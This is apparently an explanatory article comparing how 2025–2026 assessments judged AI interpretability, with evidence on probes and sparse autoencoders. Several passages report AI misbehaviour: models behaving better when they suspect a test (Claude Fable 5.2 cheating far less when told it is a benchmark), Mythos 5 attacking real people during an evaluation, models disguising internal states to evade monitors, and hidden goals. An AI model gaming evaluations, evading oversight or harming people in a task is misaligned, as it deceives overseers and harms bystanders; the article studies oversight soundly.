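Bloom's part of the post describes some possible approaches. One existing technique starts from a single prompt and finds internal directions that bring out hidden behaviours. Researchers could then run the model on a large amount of ordinary text to see which passages activate those directions, but these passages might look nothing like context A. They could also start from A and adjust the text until it strongly activates the chosen direction. "None of these approaches work yet," Irving and colleagues wrote in January 2025. Bloom later helped build a benchmark for such methods, which Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) describe in *ContextBench*.

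Readers of the post raised a more basic problem. An attacker who tries hard enough can find an input that makes almost any language model produce almost any output. One commenter cited an estimate that an attacker who controls the internal encoding of a single input position can dictate about 124 word fragments of output half the time. If every model has bad contexts of this kind, finding one is little evidence of whether the model is trustworthy.

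One of the writers agreed that this was a real problem and said it made AISI's own attack teams hard to use on the task. They wanted to distinguish a model that somebody has forced into bad behaviour from one that would behave badly by itself on ordinary inputs. Another commenter suggested searching only for text that looks plausible. This would help with the bank's agent, which will encounter a later date and realistic records at work. But nobody in the discussion had a full definition, and without one it is impossible to state exactly in a safety case what the search has ruled out.

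Another comment questioned whether the model "knows" its bad contexts at all, since it may have no stored list of situations in which it would misbehave and may decide only after reasoning about the situation it is in. The writers had partly anticipated this, accepting that building a whole bad context could be harder for a model than knowing that one exists. They expect that solving only the easier cases would still remove a lot of risk.

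### Does a narrow role mean low confidence?

These limited roles could suggest a low assessment of interpretability's maturity, and there is some evidence for that reading. The Alignment Team says it doesn't know whether mechanistic interpretability will scale, and the control researchers list probes only as a possibility. Also, a problem that doesn't require full decompilation is attractive for that reason mainly if one thinks full decompilation is a long way off.

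The space that AISI's research agenda gives a method is a poor guide to how well AISI thinks the method works. Debate and asymptotic guarantees, the approach AISI's team prefers, take up most of the agenda's pages on alignment. Yet the team says in its companion post that it is "currently far from being able to develop safety cases" on this basis. Theory predicts that existing forms of debate will fail to produce approximate honesty, because a dishonest debater can easily build an argument that an honest one can't refute with a reasonable amount of effort.

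The way AISI chooses problems better explains the role it gives interpretability. AISI says it favours severe risks, and remedies that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. Its Alignment Team wanted to break alignment into smaller problems and pay experts from other fields to work on them, because researchers tend to crowd into the most appealing or tractable questions. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. It described mechanistic interpretability as already popular, which made it a less obvious place for a government to add people.

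Outside evaluators' limited access to models may also have influenced the role AISI gives interpretability. AISI doesn't give this as a reason, but an institute that tests other people's models might hesitate to plan around access it can't count on.

The agenda is better evidence of AISI's doubts about the goal of completely understanding advanced models than of its view of interpretability in general. AISI was willing to use a partial understanding of a model for specific tasks, provided that it worked better than the alternatives.

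### What had changed by December 2026

AISI published its main work on these questions in 2026 under the name Model Transparency, which doesn't appear in the 2025 agenda. Model Transparency covers more than interpretability. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues looked at how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. They interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of information: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training for honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless somebody intervenes, and recommended investing in newer techniques as fallbacks.

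Model internals are one of five sources, and the study considers how each could degrade. But this gives interpretability a more prominent place than it had in 2025, and Bloom is a co-author of the study.

AISI's December follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes tests of models before their release. Companies now typically monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. The technical report behind the piece, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

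One of those properties is that models have had to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The 2025 agenda asked researchers to prepare for models whose written reasoning reveals little, and this result suggests they have less time to do so than they might have hoped.

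AISI also found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens behavioural tests, since the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves otherwise. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of passing twenty independent tests, and a hundred such tests would have about a 98% chance of exposing it. But real tests resemble one another, and a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it, so extra tests help less than this calculation implies.

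Mythos 5.2 isn't known to behave like the imaginary model, and a model can consider that something might be a test without acting on the thought. There is some evidence, though, that a closely related model does act on it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A tester who ran only the labelled version would have put Fable 5.2's cheating at about a fifth of the unlabelled rate.

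When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation isn't real. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real harm.

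White-box methods are attractive here because asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test suggests that it is. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe can detect this awareness from a model's internal states. In principle, researchers could also shift the internal state away from "this is a test", much as they can with refusal, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

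Anthropic already uses interpretability tools for part of this. An investigator examines what was active inside the model during each audit, and a judge scores how strongly the readings link the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This standard is stricter than the one behind AISI's 96%, which counts every case where the model considered the possibility of a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

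Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators need more access to models' internals for this reason. Apollo has an interest in more access as an evaluator, but its argument depends on whether white-box methods work on the models that matter, not on who makes it. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of both AISI reports, gave a personal view that hidden goals planted by researchers can usually be found today, for example with white-box techniques, if the model is aware of them. Taylor added that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

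## How did the Singapore Consensus judge interpretability in 2025, and what changed in 2026?

In May 2025, the first Singapore Consensus described mechanistic interpretability as a unique way to assess what goes on inside a model, and called for techniques that outperform black-box methods. The July 2026 edition asked whether new techniques have any practical advantages, although some developers had begun to use them. Its part for policymakers doesn't mention interpretability.

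### What the 2025 edition hoped for

Both editions borrow from safety engineering, in which engineers specify how a system should behave, build it, and then verify that it behaves as specified. Interpretability comes under verification, alongside adversarial testing and mathematical proof. Tegmark and colleagues therefore want it to supply evidence that a system is trustworthy. A study of how a model adds two numbers could be excellent science without providing any such evidence.

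The 2025 section on interpretability lists five items, starting with mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and colleagues write that its techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". That claim is almost true by definition, since a method has to look inside a model to assess what is there, and it doesn't imply that the assessments are accurate or reveal anything a behavioural test would miss.

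The Singapore Consensus expressed hope that researchers could find a model's representations of harmful concepts, such as deception or malice, and intervene on them. It also expressed hope that mechanistic techniques, "if thorough enough", could help developers build safety cases. That condition is hard to meet because a model may represent deception, like refusal, in places nobody has found.

Mechanistic techniques might also show whether other safety methods, such as unlearning, have worked. Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, like how to make a biological weapon. A model that answers badly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. Researchers might be able to tell which by checking whether the model still represents the right answer internally when it gives a wrong one. Tegmark and colleagues report that dozens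 of steps of retraining on harmful data were often enough to undo even the best protections against tampering.

The other method is monitoring a model's written reasoning. Models had sometimes justified an answer with a logical argument when they had relied on a hint, such as the correct option always being "B". Someone who reads only the argument may find nothing wrong with it. A researcher with access to the model's internals could try to suppress its representation of the hint and see whether the answer changes.

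In a section on systems that are safe by design, the 2025 edition describes its most ambitious use of interpretability, which is to extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can prove correct. Tegmark and colleagues expect this to work for only some abilities, just as a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognises her own mother. The 2026 edition still lists the idea, but says that methods for quantifying safety aren't common or practical for the most advanced systems.

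#### The bar the 2025 edition set

Tegmark and colleagues describe the research frontier as "developing scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines" for identifying and addressing flaws. Such techniques must work on large models, outperform black-box methods and, ideally, help fix the flaws they find. Since Tegmark and colleagues list this as a goal, they evidently thought the field had not reached it, which makes the 2025 edition less admiring than the word "uniquely" suggests.

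A fair comparison of the two kinds of method requires models with known flaws. The 2025 edition has a separate section on such models, called model organisms after the mice used to study disease. For example, researchers could take a model like the one that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, and ask two teams to find the flaw, one with access to the weights and one without. Knowing the flaw in advance partly solves the problem of having no correct answer to check an interpretation against.

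Tegmark and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research on model organisms. The 2026 edition has no section on them, which is odd because model organisms could help answer its main question about interpretability.

#### The other four items

In the 2025 edition, explainability means attributing a model's behaviour to features of its input, as saliency maps do. Such explanations can help people diagnose errors and decide who is accountable for a failure, but Tegmark and colleagues call current tools "often unreliable".

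The 2026 edition has no item on explainability. Its companion report on AI agents covers a related problem, "legibility", which means that people should be able to understand an agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning. One proposal is that agents provide a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and indicators of whether the agent followed the rules. These records would help a reviewer reconstruct what an agent did, but they wouldn't explain how the underlying model made its choices.

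A third item covers whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The 2026 edition moves this item to its chapter on control, where the concern is whether people can monitor a model in use.

The fourth item is tracing a behaviour back to particular examples in the training data. Suppose a model resists being shut down. If researchers could trace this to stories about rebellious robots, the developer could train another model without those stories and see whether the behaviour disappears. The 2025 Singapore Consensus called for more efficient ways to do this, and for a way to predict what data a model needs to learn a given behaviour. The 2026 edition moves the topic to its section on training data and presents it as a way to choose safer data.

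The last item is the study of goals. Nobody can inspect a model's goals directly, and its behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. Tegmark and colleagues wanted concrete definitions and measures of goals, and research on how models represent them. The definitions matter for the rest of the work because researchers can't recognise a goal without knowing what counts as one.

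The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no separate item on goals. Its chapter on risk instead includes the question of how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that could undermine human control. Researchers can measure how often this happens from behaviour alone, but working out why is harder.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 section has only two items, mechanistic interpretability and the cognitive science of AI models. The table compares what the two editions say about mechanistic interpretability. The comparison about truth comes from the sections on honesty, and the rest come from the sections on interpretability.

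| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section title | "Interpretability" | "Understanding system behavior and cognition" |
| What the techniques offer | They "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition" | It is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" they offer |
| Knowing what a model takes to be true | In some cases they "can determine" this | In some cases they "can suggest" this |
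| Safety cases | They could help, "if thorough enough" | No specific mention |
| Checks on other safety methods | Unlearning and written reasoning | No mention |
| What new techniques must compete with | Black-box baselines | "Simple mechanistic or black-box baselines" |
| Main research goal | Develop scalable techniques that beat the baselines | Find out "if and how" new techniques offer practical advantages |
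| Use by developers | No mention | Some use them to supplement alignment evaluations and monitor models in operation |

In the summary at the top of its 2026 section, the Singapore Consensus says under "Advantages" that interpretability techniques offer unique ways to identify and address deception and other harmful behaviour. Under "Challenges", it expresses doubt about how much unique, practical value mechanistic interpretability has. These statements are compatible, because a technique can work in a way that no other does and still find only problems that methods needing fewer resources would have found.

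#### More methods to beat

In 2025, a new technique had to beat black-box methods. Casper and Mindermann add simple mechanistic methods to the comparison. They don't list these methods, but a linear probe is an obvious candidate.

Suppose researchers test three methods of detecting deception on 100 deceptive answers, and all three have the same false alarm rate. The black-box baseline, a second AI model that reads the transcripts, catches 70 of the answers. A linear probe catches 80, and a new method that uses a sparse autoencoder catches 75. The new method meets the 2025 standard because it beats the black-box baseline, but it would struggle to meet the 2026 standard because the linear probe is simpler and catches more.

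The new method might still be worth having if it catches answers the others miss. Suppose that the transcript reader and the probe together catch 90 of the 100 answers, and that the new method catches 75, including 6 of the 10 they both miss. Running all three would then catch 96. If all 75 were among the 90, the new method would add nothing. Its score is 75 in both cases, so researchers who want to show unique value have to report which cases each method catches, as well as how many. They also have to count the extra false alarms from a third method.

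As examples of practical use, Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's use of interpretability alongside its alignment evaluations, and Google DeepMind's work on probes for its Gemini models. Probes are among the simplest white-box methods. In the wider comparison, their use counts in favour of reading a model's internals, but it doesn't show whether the newer, more elaborate techniques are worth the extra effort.

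#### Testing unlearning by retraining

The 2026 edition no longer suggests mechanistic checks on unlearning. It relies instead on retraining tests, in which researchers train the model on harmful data and see how quickly the dangerous ability returns. It reports that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of this training. The 2025 edition gave a lower figure, dozens of steps, but the two figures may not describe the same methods.

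A retraining test checks whether an attacker could restore the ability, which is what matters most to a government. Testers need access to the weights but don't have to interpret them. However, the test covers only the attacks they try. A good mechanistic check could detect that the knowledge is still there even if those attacks fail.

### Studying behaviour instead of internals

The new item on cognitive science covers research that studies an AI model much as a psychologist studies a person. Researchers run experiments and look for patterns in the model's behaviour, without trying to identify its internal concepts or algorithms. The section probably has a new title because "Interpretability" would poorly describe work that mostly doesn't look inside the model.

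Some of this research predicts a model's behaviour from the problem it was trained to solve. For example, a model trained to predict text might do better when the right answer is a common phrase than when it is a rare one, even if the two questions are equally hard for a person. Other research studies personas, the characters a model presents to its users, to learn how coherent they are and whether they persist in new situations.

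A stable persona would be useful evidence for safety. Suppose a coding assistant always admits when its code has failed. If it does this because it is generally honest, it will probably also admit to deleting a file by mistake. If it has only learned to be honest about failed code, there is much less reason to expect this.

Casper and Mindermann say that research into "model psychology" is unlikely to be enough for very strong assurances. They don't explain this in detail, but their chapter on risk assessment supplies a reason, which is that the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave.

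Behavioural tests fall far short of a strong assurance. If the coding assistant is honest in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of dishonesty could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 dishonest answers in a million uses. Even this assumes that real use resembles the tests. A theory of the model's persona could justify more confidence, but the assurance would then depend on the theory being right.

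Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, because they may behave differently when they are being tested. The 2026 edition describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model often said that it might be in a test. The evaluator, Apollo Research, concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

White-box methods seem useful here, since a probe can detect a model's awareness that it is being tested. The writers suggest removing clues that give the test away, making tests harder to game, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and designing controls that are hard to evade, but they don't specifically suggest looking for this awareness in the model's internal state. They also call for secure access that would let outsiders "detect and neutralize" awareness of tests, which could include white-box work.

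### What the 2026 edition tells policymakers

The 2026 edition has a four-page section for policymakers called "Research Priorities by Policy Area". Casper and Mindermann intend it to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. It names the most urgent research in each of seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, mental health and loss of control.

None of the seven areas mentions interpretability or refers readers to the section that discusses it. The closest match is the area on loss of control, whose priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and written reasoning that people can read and trust. An official who read only this part would not learn that evaluators could use better access to examine models' internals.

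The omission is weaker evidence of the writers' opinion of interpretability than it may seem. The policymakers' part refers to 16 of the main report's 21 numbered research sections. Besides interpretability, it leaves out honesty, interaction between agents, quantitative verification, and infrastructure for agents. Its policy areas also mostly correspond to kinds of harm, so research on a particular harm fits them more easily than research on a general tool such as interpretability. The 2026 edition acknowledges that its contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities.

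Interpretability had not lost a place that it held in 2025, because the first edition had no separate part for policymakers. The nearest equivalent was *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to organise the conference. The article summarised the three main areas of research for a policy audience and didn't mention interpretability either.

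The policymakers' part does rate the maturity of one field, the science of child safety and image-based abuse, which Casper and Mindermann call "comparatively mature". They say that the main obstacles there are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. The main obstacle for interpretability comes earlier, because researchers still have to show that the newer techniques are worth adopting.

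### Lower confidence or a more exact question?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives a more exact version of the 2025 research goal for interpretability, but it also seems less confident about what existing techniques reveal.

Several details support reading the 2026 change as a move to a more exact question. The 2025 edition already treated beating black-box methods as unfinished work. Its claim of uniqueness was about access to a model's internals, so the 2026 edition's doubt about practical value doesn't contradict it. The 2026 edition also reports more practical use than the 2025 edition did. It drops the remark about safety cases, but its introduction to verification still says that techniques of this kind can play a central role in them, so the remark may have been cut for length.

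The format of the 2026 edition may also make the judgement look harsher. Its research sections open with a short list of updates, advantages and challenges, so the writers had to name a weakness in every field. But they question whether mechanistic interpretability is useful, and few other fields receive such a basic challenge. The first challenge listed for adversarial testing, for example, is that testers sometimes miss vulnerabilities, which assumes that the testing is useful. The challenge to scalable oversight is almost as basic, since the writers say that it isn't uniquely useful for safety and could add to the risks.

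The clearest sign of lower confidence is in the sections on honesty. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that mechanistic techniques can, in some cases, "determine" what a system takes to be true. In 2026 the verb is "suggest". Both editions cite the same 2023 paper, by Marks and Tegmark, so the writers changed how much weight they put on it. With so many contributors, a single objection might have been enough to change the word. "Suggest" is more defensible, because a pattern in a model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones might track something that usually goes with truth, such as what most people would say.

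The change affects what evaluators can conclude about lying. Both editions define dishonesty as asserting something that the model internally "believes" to be false, so an evaluator needs evidence of the belief as well as the statement. If a probe could determine what a model believes, a false statement and a probe reading would be enough to show that the model had lied. If the probe gives only suggestive evidence of the belief, the evaluator also has to rule out an honest mistake, for example by checking whether the model answers correctly when it has nothing to gain from lying.

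## How far do the assessments agree, and are they independent?

Of the four tests of maturity, the assessments agree most clearly on whether interpretability consistently outperforms simpler methods, and none of them reports that it does. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because many of the same people worked on the assessments and on the research they cite.

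The table uses the latest version of each document. For the Singapore Consensus, that is the July 2026 edition, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) oversaw as its steering committee. An empty cell means the document gives no view.

| | The Report, February 2026 | AISI's agenda, May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations | They need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead | | In some cases they can suggest what a model takes to be true |
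| Advantage over baselines | Rarely competitive in practice | White-box and other methods should each have advantages in some situations | Unclear |
| Use in practice | Little use in production systems | | Some developers use them in evaluations and to monitor running models |
| Strength of assurance | They could support stronger assurances, but experts disagree about their promise | They might help show that training has explored enough behaviours | |

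Only the row on baselines is full, and its cells differ slightly. "Rarely competitive" implies that researchers have compared the tools with baselines and found that they usually did worse, whereas "unclear" implies that the question is unsettled. The 2026 edition of the Report contains both positions. A few pages after the table entry that calls the tools rarely competitive, Bengio and colleagues write that methods for interpreting a model's computations are not "known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques", a weaker claim that could be true even if no tool had been shown to do worse.

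The apparent disagreement in the row on use may only reflect the dates of the evidence. The Report's evidence stops before December 2025, while the Singapore document cites work from 2026 for both of its examples.

AISI's agenda adds little to any agreement about how well the tools work now, because its two entries in the table are an expectation and a hope. The doubts that AISI's Alignment Team has about scaling appear in a companion post.

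### Worth researching or ready to use?

A method can deserve a place on a list of research priorities because it would be valuable if it worked, so its inclusion doesn't imply that anyone should rely on it yet. Governments fund research on fusion power, for example, but none of them plans next winter's electricity supply around it.

In the introduction to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding models would help people monitor them for dangerous behaviour and predict what they will do in new situations. They add that it might teach scientists something new, for example about protein folding, which some models predict better than any tool people have designed. But they also write that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

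In their account, researchers reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The obvious parts are neurons, layers and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), but none of these divides the network cleanly into separate functions. The methods used instead, such as sparse autoencoders, lack solid theoretical foundations. Because researchers have not solved the first step of dividing the network into parts, there is equally good reason to do more research and not to rely on the results.

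Many of the people who wrote this review work on interpretability at companies and research groups such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. They have an interest in concluding that the field deserves more research, so their support for it is fairly weak evidence. Their admission that the field has far to go is stronger evidence, because it runs against that interest.

The two judgements are partly connected. Poor results so far leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are also some evidence that the approach will never work. A funder therefore needs to know how likely further research is to succeed, but none of the three assessments estimates this.

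AISI and the Singapore Consensus treat interpretability as worth researching, while the Report makes no recommendations. The Report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus judge how well the techniques work today, which AISI's agenda mostly doesn't. If the two judgements are counted separately, each has the support of at most two documents.

### The same people and papers

Two works support much of what the Report's 2026 edition says about interpretability: the review by Sharkey and colleagues, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems whose safety people can verify. These works are the edition's only sources for the claim that interpretability and formal verification have seen little use in production systems.

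Several people who helped to produce the assessments also co-wrote these works:

| | The Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Co-wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee, then steering committee | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator, then lead writer | *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser to the Chair | Writing coordinator, then lead writer | |
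| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee, then steering committee | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
| Max Tegmark | | Planning committee and writing coordinator, then steering committee | Both |

The Report and the Singapore Consensus also share less senior contributors. Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers in 2026, contributed to the second Singapore Consensus, as did two of the Report's chapter leads.

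AISI has looser ties to the other assessments. Nine of its staff served in the secretariat for the Report's 2026 edition, alongside five people from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. A secretariat organises the work but doesn't control the findings, so this link matters less than a shared writer would. One of the nine, Freya Hempleman, also contributed to the first Singapore Consensus. AISI's Joseph Bloom co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which lists him under another employer, Decode Research.

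The documents also draw on one another. The first Singapore Consensus, by Tegmark and colleagues, drew on the Report, and the Report's 2026 edition cited that document in turn. The second Singapore Consensus is, in its own words, an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. This circular citation could have made a single opinion seem better supported than it was. That doesn't seem to have happened with interpretability, because the Report cites research papers, not the Singapore Consensus, for its verdict.

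The harshest part of that verdict, "rarely competitive", also comes from outside the group. Bengio and colleagues support it with *AxBench* (2025), which compares sparse autoencoders with simple baselines and was written entirely by people who did not contribute to the Report's 2026 edition. For the more hopeful claim in the same table entry, that such tools allow more confident assurances of safety, they cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-wrote. Any bias from this overlap probably made the entry more favorable.

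Casper's own papers cover both the value of examining a model's internals and the limits of monitoring them. He led *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which supports giving auditors access to a model's internals. He also co-wrote a paper with Jordan Taylor, who later led AISI's work on oversight. That paper showed how attackers can disguise a model's internal states to get past monitors, and the Report cites it to support its warning that such monitors aren't robust.

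None of this is improper, since few people know the field well enough to judge it, and most of them do research in it. But readers can find the overlap only by comparing the list of contributors with more than a thousand references. The reference list marks work from AI companies with an asterisk but doesn't mark work by the Report's own contributors.

### How much is overlapping agreement worth?

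A simple calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. If three assessors are each right 80% of the time about whether a method is ready, and a reader starts with no opinion either way, one verdict of "not ready" should make the reader 80% confident that the method isn't ready.

If all three assessors work separately and reach the same verdict, the odds that it is correct rise to (0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64 to 1, which is about 98% confidence. If two of them repeat the first, confidence should stay at the 80% that one verdict supports.

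Now suppose the reader can't tell which of these happened and thinks both equally likely. The chance of seeing three verdicts of "not ready" is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 if the method isn't ready, and

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 if it is.

The reader's confidence should be 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.104), or about 86%. A 50% chance that the extra verdicts only repeat the first removes about two-thirds of the confidence they would have added if they were independent.

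Nobody knows the right figure for the real assessments, and people who work on two documents don't necessarily copy one into the other. But choosing entirely different writers would only partly solve the problem, because a new team would read much of the same research. If *AxBench* turned out to be misleading, everyone who relied on it would make the same mistake.

The nominated experts, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups reviewed the Report's 2026 edition. Two of the companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have invested in interpretability and had the expertise and motive to challenge an unfair verdict. The phrase "rarely competitive" still appeared in the final text, which is some evidence that the verdict wasn't just one writer's prejudice.

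Still, reviewing a draft is different from reaching an independent judgement, because reviewers start from what the writers have already concluded. A nominee who specialises in labour markets may also have nothing to say about a table entry on sparse autoencoders. The Report names its reviewers but doesn't include their comments, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone challenged this verdict. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes its reviewers' comments with its authors' replies.

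AISI's agenda comes closest to an independent judgement, because AISI's staff set the priorities for their own work. However, it contains less than the other documents about whether interpretability is ready.

### How the assessments record disagreement

In the Report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that there is "significant debate among experts" over the promise of interpretability and formal verification. They don't say who disagrees, how many experts are on each side, or what evidence would change their minds. The sentence also combines two quite different fields, and an expert might have high hopes for reading a model's internal states but none for proving theorems about the model.

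In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the writers mention disagreement about how to rank the priorities but don't say which ones are in dispute.

The IPCC has its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

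Such a scale would probably separate claims in the Report that now look equally solid. "Rarely competitive" might be marked as having limited evidence, since the table entry cites a single study for it. The claim of little use in production, which both sides could accept, might receive a higher confidence rating.

Without these ratings, a policymaker can't tell a well-tested negative result from a lack of testing. If good comparisons show that the tools perform worse than other methods, it may be time to fund those methods, but if few good comparisons exist, it makes sense to fund more of them.

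Changes in wording between editions are also hard to interpret. The Report's move from "not consistently competitive" to "rarely competitive" could mean that the evidence got worse, that the writers became more confident in the same evidence, or that they only wanted a shorter phrase. A stated confidence level in each edition would have helped distinguish these explanations.

A rating scale has drawbacks too. The IPCC has years to work on each assessment, but a carefully chosen rating for an AI technique could be out of date within months. A scale could also make a guess look more precise than it is, and it wouldn't make the assessments more independent if the same small group chose the ratings.

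Surveying more experts could help show how much they disagree about interpretability. The Report's team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition, and the same approach could work here. Experts could estimate the chance that, by a given date, a team with access to a model's internals will find more planted flaws than a team without it. Answers spread from 10% to 90% would show a real split, while answers clustered around 30% would suggest that experts agree more than "significant debate" implies.

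## Did the technical evidence bear the assessments out?

The technical evidence mostly supported the assessments. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support their doubts about whether the newer interpretability tools beat simpler methods, and none of these studies shows that a model is safe by examining its internals. The Report's February 2026 claim that interpretability had seen little use in production systems became outdated fastest, as Google had already put probes into the versions of its Gemini model that customers use. But those probes detect dangerous requests without explaining how Gemini works, so whether they contradict the Report depends on whether such probes count as interpretability.

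### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Some of the clearest evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from researchers who hoped they would succeed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of its effort into them, but had no list of a model's true features to check the results against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those containing a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). They published the results in March 2025.

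The researchers trained their detectors on the internal states of Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models, as it processed 4,046 requests. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, an almost perfect score. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder did much worse. One that used about 20 features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only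 about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoder was losing useful information. They had it reconstruct each internal state from its features, then trained a linear probe on the reconstructions. The probe's score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training examples seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe trained on that data might have learned to detect question marks. The team fixed the problem before making the comparison, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it.

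Even this benefit may not need an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods exposed accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as autoencoders did. The two studies share two co-authors, so they aren't fully independent, but a different group produced *AxBench*, the comparison behind the Report's "rarely competitive" judgment.

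DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, but it didn't call them useless. A single task involving harmful intent can't show that they are, and the concept may be too vague for any small set of features to capture.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later conference paper from 2026, used synthetic data with known features because the true features of a real model are not known. It reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

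A dictionary can rebuild data well from the wrong entries. Suppose a model represents colour and vehicle separately, as "blue", "red", "car" and "bus". A dictionary with entries for "blue car", "red car", "blue bus" and "red bus" could rebuild every combination exactly, with only one entry active each time. Each entry would be easy to read, but none would be a feature that the model uses.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the negative results for sparse autoencoders come from using them for the wrong tasks. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts, but consider them especially good at discovering unknown ones. The question-mark feature fits this argument, since nobody would have thought to train a probe for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues' results count against it, at least for discoveries about data.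 Discoveries about a model's intentions would matter more to the assessments but are harder to score.

### Looking for a hidden objective

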